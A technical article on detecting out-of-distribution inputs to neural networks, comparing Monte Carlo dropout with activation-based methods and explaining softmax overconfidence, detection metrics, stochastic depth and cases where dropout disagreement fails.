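# Detecting unfamiliar inputs to neural networks: Monte Carlo dropout compared with activation monitoring

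## What an unfamiliar input is and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs to a deployed neural network that do not resemble its training data. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal will label a photograph of a car as one of those ten, often giving that label a high probability. In a hospital or a mail-sorting office, it would be better to flag such an input and pass it to a person.

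Two families of detector use the network itself to identify unfamiliar inputs. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout runs the same input through the network many times, with random units switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs differ. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) supplied the theory for this method. Activation monitoring runs the network once and compares its activations with a record made on the training data.

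### How a classifier arrives at a confident answer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU unit is either on or off for any given input. A layer of ReLU units computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is the weights, b the constants and x the incoming numbers.

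The last layer of a classifier outputs one score, called a logit, per class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For three classes with logits z₁, z₂ and z₃, the first class gets e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by ten raises the first probability to 0.99995, although the order of the classes and the relative spacing of their scores stay the same. The top probability measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, not whether the input belongs to any of them.

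Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the consequence with a sketch of an idealised two-class problem. The input is a single number, and the training data lie in an interval in the middle of the axis. A curve shows the function whose output goes into the softmax. The training data constrain the curve only inside that interval, and at a point far outside it the curve's value is so large that softmax assigns the input to class 1 with probability 1. A shaded band around the curve shows the uncertainty about the function. Passing the whole band through softmax, instead of the curve alone, gives a spread of probabilities at the distant point, which better reflects what the training data can support there.

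Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this effect for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and computes a weighted sum plus a constant within each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, almost any input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters one region and stays there. The logits then grow linearly with the factor, the gap between the leading logit and the rest widens, and the top probability tends to 1. The proof assumes only that no two classes have identical weights in a region.

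The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. It also does not cover every network design. Hein and colleagues prove that a network built on distances to its training points approaches equal class probabilities far from those points. A 2023 follow-up, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proves that adding a suitable extra output class rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

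Ordinary networks show a milder version of the problem on real images. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its top probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. It still averaged 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on the MNIST handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 0.91.

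### New classes, new conditions and noise

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a source as OOD if the training distribution has almost no probability in the regions where that source's inputs concentrate. For example, a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals because the dataset contains no cars.

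A "different source" can mean several things. The input may show an object of a class absent from the training data (semantic shift), or a familiar class under new conditions, such as different lighting, a different style or a worse camera (covariate shift). It may also be noise that shows no object at all. Hein and colleagues made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. Such noise is not always the easiest input to detect, since their CIFAR-10 network was more confident on it than on house numbers.

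Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag familiar objects in new conditions. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as a dog, so the classifier should label it and the detector should let it through. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) follow the same rule in *COOkeD*. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should flag such shifts because they can make the network's output unreliable. An alarm on the blurry dog is therefore an error under the first convention and a success under the second. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled images to the in-distribution test set, a setting known as full-spectrum detection, every current approach performed markedly worse.

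New classes also vary a good deal in difficulty, so benchmarks separate near-OOD from far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet is a much larger photograph collection, with 1,000 classes in its usual version. For ImageNet, they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they used how well existing detectors had performed on each dataset, and "near" therefore partly reflects difficulty for those detectors.

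The extreme case is the Viceroy butterfly, which looks almost the same as the Monarch. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 ImageNet classifiers whose training classes include the Monarch but not the Viceroy. Every classifier labelled more than half of the Viceroys as Monarchs. A black line across the hindwing distinguishes the two species, but a person without training would probably miss it too.

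### Two sources of uncertainty

A classifier can be justifiably uncertain about a familiar input. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, uses roulette to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A gambler who knows a wheel's exact odds still cannot predict the next spin, no matter how many spins they watch. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant data. A gambler who must choose among several wheels without knowing how each one works can reduce this uncertainty by watching more spins.

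A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, because it remains ambiguous even if the training set holds thousands of 4s and 9s. A letter shown to a digit classifier is a case of epistemic uncertainty. The two cases can't be distinguished from the softmax output alone, since two classes at 0.5 each may result from either an ambiguous digit or an unfamiliar symbol. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should respond to the epistemic uncertainty, though Manchingal notes recent work that questions whether the two kinds separate cleanly in large networks.

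### Dropout as a training technique

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting, in which a large network fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Hinton (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reduced overfitting by leaving out a random half of the units on each training case. This keeps a unit from becoming useful only in combination with a few specific others, because those others are often missing.

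For each training input, the training program draws a 0 or a 1 for every unit subject to dropout and multiplies the unit's output by it. Each combination of draws leaves a different thinned network, so ten such units allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe training as sampling from an exponentially large number of thinned networks.

Dropout is normally turned off after training. The full network then runs once, with its weights multiplied by the probability that a unit stayed on during training. Suppose a unit outputs 0.8, feeds the next layer through a weight of 1, and stayed on half the time in training. Its average contribution was 0.4, and halving the weight gives the same 0.4 with the unit always on. This single run approximates the average output of all the thinned networks with very little computation, but it doesn't show how much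 their outputs differed. MC dropout measures that spread by continuing to switch units off at random at test time, a procedure Gal and Ghahramani interpret as a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input a score, with higher scores here meaning more unfamiliar, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms on familiar ones, so the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies over its whole range.

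The area is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, there are nine pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input at 0.3 scores above 0.1 and 0.2 but below 0.4, and the other two unfamiliar inputs score above all three familiar ones. The unfamiliar input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Values well below 0.5 mean that familiar inputs tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hein and colleagues produced an AUROC of 0.035 by altering noise images until the CIFAR-10 network became as confident as possible about them.

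FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. It measures a detector's error rate on one group of inputs when it classes 95% of the other group correctly, but papers differ on which group counts as positive. *OpenOOD*, the 2022 version of the benchmark, treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted. Zhang and colleagues, in the next version of the same benchmark, treat OOD inputs as positive, and by that definition FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. *OpenMIBOOD*, a medical-imaging benchmark from 2025, calls OOD inputs positive but still measures FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of in-distribution inputs are classed correctly.

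The choice of positive class can change the number a lot. Say the 0.3 in the example were 0.15, and the detector had to get all of one group right, since three inputs are too few for 95%. It would miss one of the three unfamiliar inputs if it had to let every familiar input through, but raise false alarms on two of the three familiar inputs if it had to catch every unfamiliar one. Swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the scores does not change AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

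AUROC doesn't account for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate will raise about 500 false alarms and catch at most 10 real cases, yet its AUROC may still be excellent. AUROC also depends heavily on the choice of OOD data. For each of 525 classifiers, Galil and colleagues sorted new classes into eleven levels of difficulty by how confident the classifier was on them. Detection got worse as the level rose and was close to chance at the hardest level.

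A top softmax probability of 0.8 on a house number makes no sense as a measure of confidence, but it can still serve as a detection score if familiar images usually get more. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability this way, treating low values as the sign of an unfamiliar input, and reached an AUROC of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 against a mixture of scene photographs and noise. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, a 2021 analysis, collects published softmax AUROCs as low as 0.726, averaged over various datasets, and as high as 0.988, for digits against handwritten characters from other alphabets. Hein and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.850 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, but with a high FPR95 of 0.783.

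Softmax confidence requires no computation beyond the classifier's normal run, so a more elaborate detector is worth using only if it outperforms softmax confidence. MC dropout tries to do so by measuring how much the outputs of perturbed copies of the network differ for the same input. Activation monitoring instead checks whether the network's internal state resembles earlier ones.

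## How Monte Carlo dropout turns one network into an ensemble

MC dropout runs the same input through a random sample of a network's thinned versions and compares the outputs. The method changes neither the network nor its training, so Gal and Ghahramani could apply it to existing designs.

### The algorithm

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. At test time, leave dropout on. Draw a mask, meaning a 0 or a 1 for every unit subject to dropout, with the same probabilities as in training.
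3. Run the input through the network with the units at 0 switched off, and store the output. This is one stochastic pass.
4. Repeat with a fresh mask each time until there are T outputs.
5. Average the T outputs to get the prediction, and measure their spread to get the uncertainty.

"Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by random sampling. Here, the quantity is the network's average output over all possible dropout masks. Even thirty units under dropout allow more than a billion masks, so the method estimates the average from a random sample of them.

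A small example shows what the passes add. Suppose a two-class network has dropout on three units just before the output, and for some input these units add 2, 1 and −1 to the lead of the first class's logit over the second's. With all three on, the lead is 2 and softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Now suppose each unit stays on with probability 0.5, and the contribution of each unit that stays on is doubled to keep the average lead at 2. Gal and Ghahramani note that programs often rescale this way during training, so the weights don't need to be shrunk afterwards. The eight possible masks give leads of 6, 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −2. The first class's probability ranges from 0.998 down to 0.12 and averages 0.73. The full network's 0.88 is therefore higher than the average of the thinned networks, and it doesn't show that one mask in eight reverses the decision.

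The passes are independent, so a computer can run them in parallel, which is why Gal and Ghahramani describe the running time as constant. Elapsed time does stay constant if the hardware has enough spare capacity, but the amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of passes, T.

### Dropout training read as Bayesian inference

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one value for each weight. The distribution allows for the possibility that several settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well.

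Write ω for all the weights together, and X and Y for the training inputs and their labels. The prior p(ω) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The posterior p(ω | X, Y) describes which remain plausible afterwards. To predict the label y* of a new input x*, a Bayesian averages the network's prediction over the posterior:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

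Weight settings that agree on the training data may disagree elsewhere, so the averaged prediction should become less certain for unfamiliar inputs. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to be as close to the posterior as its form allows. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

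Gal and Ghahramani choose a q that dropout already produces. For each layer i, a random weight matrix has the form

Wᵢ = Mᵢ · diag(zᵢ), with each zᵢⱼ drawn from Bernoulli(pᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the matrix of learned weights, and Wᵢ is the matrix used in one pass. Each zᵢⱼ is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so pᵢ is the probability of keeping a unit, and the dropout rate is 1 − pᵢ. diag(zᵢ) is the square matrix with these values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying Mᵢ by it sets column j to zero if zᵢⱼ is 0 and leaves the column unchanged otherwise. Column j holds the weights that carry the output of unit j into layer i, so setting it to zero has the same effect as switching that unit off. For example, if Mᵢ has rows (0.6, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.9) and zᵢ = (1, 0), then Wᵢ has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0).

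To bring q as close as possible to the posterior, variational inference minimises

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The integral rewards a q whose networks give high probability to the correct training labels. The KL term penalises a q that is far from the prior, which discourages overfitting. Computing the integral exactly would require running every mask on every training example, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random mask per example, as in dropout training. For a classifier, the negative log probability of the correct label is the ordinary softmax loss.

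The KL term comes out at approximately

Σᵢ ( pᵢl²/2 · ‖Mᵢ‖² + l²/2 · ‖mᵢ‖² )

where ‖Mᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in layer i, mᵢ holds the layer's constants, and l is the prior length-scale, a number that sets how strongly the prior favours small weights and slowly varying functions. This is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Dividing everything by the number of training examples N and by a precision τ gives the usual loss for dropout training:

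(1/N) Σₙ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ Σᵢ ( ‖Wᵢ‖² + ‖bᵢ‖² )

E is the loss on one example, ŷₙ the network's output for it, bᵢ the biases of layer i, and λ the strength of weight decay. The precision τ is the inverse of the variance of the assumed output noise, and Gal and Ghahramani set it to 1 for classification. The weight terms in the two expressions match when λ = pl²/(2Nτ). Training with dropout and weight decay is therefore a form of variational inference.

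The match depends on several approximations, which Gal and Ghahramani set out in an appendix. Their derivation starts from a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of each process into the next. The derivation replaces the exact covariance function, which describes how strongly a function's values at two inputs vary together, with an average over a finite number of random terms. Each term becomes a hidden unit of the network.

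The KL divergence from a continuous prior becomes infinite if q puts weights at exactly zero. The appendix therefore replaces each of the two possible values with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, whose standard deviation of about 10⁻³³ is so small that a computer would round it away. The divergence is then large but finite, and the large part is a constant that does not affect training. The weight-decay formula also assumes that each layer has many units.

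"Approximate Bayesian" describes the training objective. Minimising the KL divergence finds the best approximation q within the chosen family, but that q may still be far from the posterior. In this family, each weight is either its learned value or zero, and the designer normally sets the probability of each before training. Some researchers dispute that the resulting spread of predictions is Bayesian uncertainty at all.

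### The predictive mean and variance

Once q stands in for the posterior, averaging over it requires only random masks. For a network that predicts a single number, with ŷₜ as the output of pass t, Gal and Ghahramani estimate

mean ≈ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance ≈ τ⁻¹ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ( (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ )²

If four passes return 3, 5, 4 and 4, and τ is 10, the mean is 4, the variance among the passes is 0.5, and the total variance is 0.6. The term τ⁻¹ stands for noise in the data and is the same for every input, so only the variance among the passes can distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Gal and Ghahramani add that the outputs may cluster around several values, in which case a mean and a variance describe them only partly.

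They tested the idea on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record and had them extrapolate. At a point far beyond the training data, the standard single run predicted 0, in the dataset's rescaled units, with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's average was also wrong, but the predictions from its individual passes were widely spread. With ReLU units, the spread kept growing with distance from the data, while with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, it stayed bounded.

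In a second demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani used a digit classifier with dropout only before its last layer. They rotated an image of a 1 in twelve steps and ran 100 passes at each. The network labelled the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the images labelled 5, the ranges of the leading classes' logits overlapped and the softmax outputs varied enormously from pass to pass, which is good reason to distrust the label. The demonstration covers only one digit and gives no detection rate.

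The quantitative tests in the same paper use held-out data from the same sources as the training data, so they provide little evidence of how the spread behaves on OOD inputs. On ten standard regression datasets, MC dropout gave the held-out answers a higher average log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods did, which means that its predicted mean and spread together fitted the answers better.

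### Shared weights and separately trained networks

An ensemble is a group of models that process the same input, so that a program can average or compare their outputs. Each mask defines one thinned network, and in this sense T passes amount to an ensemble of T members. To build a deep ensemble, a designer trains several networks of the same design from different random starts and uses the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* that N networks take N times as much computation to train and to run as one. MC dropout trains and stores only one network, but ten passes through it take as much computation as one pass through each of ten networks.

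The members also differ from one another in a more limited way than those of a deep ensemble, which are trained separately. Separate training runs can reach quite different solutions, so a given weight might be 0.7 in one network and −0.3 in another. Under MC dropout, that weight would be either 0.7 or 0 in every pass, apart from any rescaling. Two separately trained networks may also have learned to respond to different features of an image, whereas the thinned networks all use subsets of the same learned features.

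The amount of disagreement depends partly on the dropout rate. For dropout just before the output, there is a simple formula. If unit j contributes cⱼ to a logit when every unit is on, each unit stays on with probability p, and the program divides the surviving contributions by p, then the variance of the logit across masks is

((1 − p)/p) · Σⱼ cⱼ²

In the three-unit example, the variance is 1 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 6. The formula contains the sizes of the contributions but no comparison with the training data, so an unfamiliar input raises the variance only if it produces larger contributions.

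The passes can agree on the class even when the logits have a large variance. If twenty units with p = 0.5 each add 1 on average to the lead of the first class, the lead has a mean of 20 and a variance of 20, a standard deviation of about 4.5, so nearly every mask gives the first class a probability close to 1. If eleven units instead add 1 on average and nine subtract 1, the variance is still 20 but the average lead is only 2, and about a quarter of the masks reverse the decision. Disagreement therefore requires units that favor different classes, and an unfamiliar input that makes them all favor the same class produces agreement.

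### Scores computed from the passes

For a classifier, each pass t returns a list of class probabilities pₜ, and the average over the passes is p̄. Four scores are common:

- Maximum mean probability is the largest entry of p̄. A low value is the sign of an unfamiliar input.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, H(p̄) = −Σ p̄ ln p̄, with the sum over the classes. It is 0 when p̄ puts everything on one class and highest when all the classes are equal.
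- Mutual information is H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes. It is 0 when all the passes return the same probabilities, and grows as they diverge.
- Variance is the variance of a class's probability across the passes, usually for the predicted class.

Gal and Ghahramani also suggest the variation ratio, the share of passes whose top class differs from the most common one.

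The table works the four scores out for three inputs to a two-class network, using natural logarithms.

| Output of the passes | Maximum mean probability | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of single passes | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.16 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

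When every pass returns (0.5, 0.5), the thinned networks all give the same uncertain prediction, as they might for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. This is the pattern to expect from aleatoric uncertainty. When half the passes give a fairly high probability to one class and half to the other, the thinned networks disagree, which is the pattern to expect from epistemic uncertainty. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so predictive entropy and maximum mean probability are the same, but mutual information and variance are higher when the networks disagree. A detector that uses predictive entropy will therefore raise false alarms on familiar but ambiguous inputs, and one that uses mutual information should raise fewer.

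When every pass returns (0.99, 0.01), no score can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a familiar one. Easy, familiar inputs typically produce this output, but a letter that every thinned network classifies as the same digit would too. The letter would go undetected, because any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the easy inputs.

Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, calculate uncertainty from the mean m and variance v of the predicted class's probability. The uncertainty is K/S, where K is the number of classes and S = m(1 − m)/v − 1. For the input with evenly split passes, S is 0.5625 and the uncertainty is about 3.6. For the two inputs on which the passes agree, v and the uncertainty both approach 0.

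One experiment ran 100 dropout passes per image through a network trained on MNIST digits. The median uncertainty was 0.33 on test digits and 19.19 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Heavy noise reduced the network's accuracy on digits to 9.74%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve, yet the median uncertainty rose only to 0.53. This small rise suggests that the passes often agreed on wrong answers. Medians don't show how far the groups overlap, so these figures can't be converted into an AUROC.

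### A test on ImageNet classifiers

In 2023, Galil and colleagues measured how much MC dropout helps ImageNet classifiers detect new classes. They ran 30 passes per image, averaged the softmax outputs and used predictive entropy as the score. They sorted the new classes into eleven levels of difficulty, or severity, separately for each combination of classifier and score, so two scores at the same level were not necessarily tested on the same images. Reusing the levels built for softmax confidence would have favoured the other scores, because those levels collect the classes on which softmax confidence performs worst.

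MC dropout detected new classes better than softmax confidence did. The gain was largest at low severity and became less significant as severity rose and detection got harder. MobileNets, small networks designed for phones, tended to gain more at low severity, while vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, tended to gain more at high severity.

This comparison changes two things, since MC dropout averages over masks and also uses entropy instead of the top probability. Entropy is also available from one ordinary run without dropout, and Galil and colleagues found that switching to entropy alone improved detection in most cases. Compared with entropy from a single run, thirty passes of MC dropout improved detection only slightly at most levels, again mainly the lower ones, though a few classifiers became much better or much worse.

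In an earlier version of the study, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv interpret the same comparison more favourably, as evidence that entropy alone does not account for the improvement. The two readings are compatible if the extra gain is real but small. Neither version tested mutual information, which measures disagreement between passes, so the results don't show whether it would have been a better score than the entropy of the passes' average. The best detector in the 2023 study used a single run and took the largest logit of a vision transformer, without softmax, as its confidence.

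The 2022 version also tested how well MC dropout ranks a classifier's own mistakes on familiar images. The procedure that had improved the detection of new classes did worse than softmax confidence at this task in all eleven networks tested, from the MobileNet and VGG families. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. It fell from 86.88 to 86.14, on a scale of 100, in the least affected network and from 86.19 to 83.94 in the most affected, while accuracy barely changed. This comparison also switched from softmax confidence to entropy, so the passes may not account for the whole drop.

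### Choosing the number of passes, the dropout rate and the layers

The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of T. For the input with evenly split passes, a class probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average of 10 passes is typically off by 0.13 and the average of 100 by 0.04. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and the uncertainty. Müller and colleagues varied T between 5 and 20 in object detectors and saw only a minor effect.

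Mutual information is more sensitive to a small T, because too few passes underestimate it. A single pass always gives 0. On the evenly split input, two random passes agree half the time, giving 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.368. The average is 0.184, half the true value.

The dropout rate affects the spread, which is zero at a rate of 0 because all the passes are identical. With the weights held fixed, the factor (1 − p)/p in the variance formula is 0.11 at a rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so the higher rate multiplies the variance of the logits by nine for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Weights trained at a given rate may compensate for this. Gal and Ghahramani compared rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on the carbon dioxide data with tanh units. The lower rate gave less uncertainty early in training, but by the end the two were almost indistinguishable.

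Small networks tolerate less dropout. For the regression datasets, where most networks had only 50 hidden units, Gal and Ghahramani used rates of 0.05 and 0.005. Even so, removing dropout raised the typical prediction error on the Boston housing data from 2.97 to 3.07 and lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59.

Adding dropout to a network already trained without it is riskier. Müller and colleagues took pretrained object detectors and continued training them with dropout active. After a little extra training, the detectors worked only at dropout rates near 0.01, which is too low to be practical. After 20 passes through the training data, two of the detectors worked at rates of up to 0.2.

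The derivation by Gal and Ghahramani places dropout before every weight layer. A layer without dropout has p = 1, so q assigns no uncertainty to its weights. Many image classifiers have dropout only near the output, as in the rotated-digit demonstration. This reduces the computation needed for repeated passes, because everything before the first dropout layer produces the same activations each time and needs to run only once. However, the spread across passes then cannot reflect uncertainty about the early features.

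Müller and colleagues compared early and late placement in three object detectors and found no general rule. They scored each placement by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and by AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. That curve plots the accuracy of the remaining detections as the most uncertain ones are discarded, so a higher AUARC means the uncertainty is better at identifying errors. In RT-DETRx, a transformer-based detector, moving dropout from the first to the last of the modified layers improved the ECE from 0.073 to 0.042 and the AUARC from 0.822 to 0.894. In YOLOv8x, a convolutional detector, the same move improved the AUARC from 0.725 to 0.824 but worsened the ECE from 0.057 to 0.064. In Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, it made both slightly worse.

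### Dropping whole blocks

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks. A residual block computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its own input x, which reaches the output by a direct route called a skip connection. Stochastic depth is a training technique that randomly leaves out whole corrections, so that the network is shallower on some training steps than on others. Monte Carlo stochastic depth keeps this going at test time, as MC dropout does with single units. In each pass, block k computes

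xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (bₖ/pₖ) · Fₖ(xₖ)

where bₖ is 1 with probability pₖ and 0 otherwise. If bₖ is 0, the input goes through unchanged. Dividing by pₖ keeps the average correction at its full size. A network with L such blocks has 2ᴸ possible versions, which differ in depth instead of in which single units are on. The method requires skip connections, since without them a dropped block would cut the network in two.

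Müller and colleagues credit earlier work on image segmentation with the first tests of the idea. They give a Bayesian interpretation modelled on Gal and Ghahramani's, though theirs is looser. They acknowledge that the KL divergence between a distribution over a finite set of networks and a continuous prior is not well defined, and they use ordinary weight decay as a practical substitute.

They then compared the method with MC dropout and with MC DropBlock, which switches off contiguous regions of a layer. All the detectors were trained on COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The table gives the setting of each method that best balanced detection accuracy and AUARC. Detection accuracy is measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. The program discards detections below the confidence threshold before scoring.

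| Detector | Method | Confidence threshold | mAP | ECE (lower is better) | AUARC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | 0.40 | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | MC DropBlock | 0.40 | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | MC stochastic depth | 0.50 | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | 0.15 | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | MC DropBlock | 0.15 | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
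| YOLOv8x | MC stochastic depth | 0.20 | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | 0.50 | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | MC DropBlock | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | MC stochastic depth | 0.50 | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

Stochastic depth had a higher AUARC than MC dropout in all three detectors and a lower ECE in two, but a slightly lower mAP in all three. Müller and colleagues attribute this to how much of the network each method removes at once. MC dropout switches off single units, which leaves the prediction mostly intact, while stochastic depth removes whole blocks, so the passes differ more.

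Part of the advantage may come from the settings. Müller and colleagues found that the confidence threshold influenced the trade-off between mAP and AUARC more than anything else did, and the two methods used different thresholds for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8x. The RT-DETRx rows are the only direct comparison, because both methods used the same threshold and layers, a drop rate of 0.2 and 20 passes. In those rows, the AUARC still rose from 0.726 to 0.784, and the mAP fell from 0.484 to 0.463.

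Both ECE and AUARC concern errors on familiar photographs. For unfamiliar inputs, Müller and colleagues used COCO-O, which shows familiar kinds of object in bad weather or as cartoons, sketches and tattoos. This is covariate shift, with no new classes, and they reported changes in predictive entropy instead of a detection rate. Stochastic depth lost its advantage on COCO-O, where its accuracy and entropy were nearly identical to those of MC dropout.

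The detectors differed much more than the methods did. On tattoos, Faster R-CNN lost about 76% of its mAP and its entropy nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx lost about 69%, but its entropy rose only marginally, as did YOLOv8x's. Müller and colleagues attribute these small rises to overconfidence in the two newer detectors. Their scoring method may also contribute. For these two detectors, they averaged a separate entropy for every class, so the many classes plainly absent from an image dilute any change in the few that are in doubt.

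## When dropout disagreement fails to rise on unfamiliar inputs

MC dropout can detect an unfamiliar input only if the passes disagree more on it than on familiar ones, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee this. Training uses only familiar inputs, so any extra disagreement elsewhere is a by-product of how the network generalises. On some simple problems the disagreement stays flat where data are missing, and in one case the reason can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Critics also dispute the Bayesian interpretation of dropout, but dropout could still be a usable detector even if it approximates the posterior poorly.

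### Dropout just before the output

The easiest case to analyse has dropout only on the last hidden layer, whose units feed the logits through a weighted sum. Write aⱼ for the activation of unit j, wⱼ for its weight to one logit, and r for the dropout rate (the 1 − p of the earlier formulas). In each pass the unit contributes wⱼaⱼmⱼ/(1 − r), where mⱼ is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise. The variance of mⱼ is r(1 − r). Dividing mⱼ by 1 − r divides its variance by (1 − r)², which leaves r/(1 − r). The units switch off independently, so their variances add up. This gives the earlier variance formula, with each contribution split into a weight and an activation:

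Var(logit) = r/(1 − r) · Σⱼ wⱼ²aⱼ²

With activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1 and −1, and r = 0.5, the four possible masks give logits of 2, 4, −2 and 0. Their variance is 5, as the formula predicts. Halving both activations gives logits of 1, 2, −1 and 0, and the variance drops to 1.25. An unfamiliar image may activate the last layer weakly because it contains few of the features the network has learned to respond to. The passes will then agree more closely on its logits than on those of a familiar image.

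Scores computed after softmax can move in opposite directions. Suppose the logit in the example is the first class's lead over the second in a two-class network. Halving the activations raises the predictive entropy slightly, from 0.664 to 0.675, because smaller leads give probabilities closer to 0.5. Mutual information falls from 0.285 to 0.119. A detector based on predictive entropy would therefore rank the weakly activating input as slightly more unfamiliar, while one based on mutual information would rank it as much more familiar.

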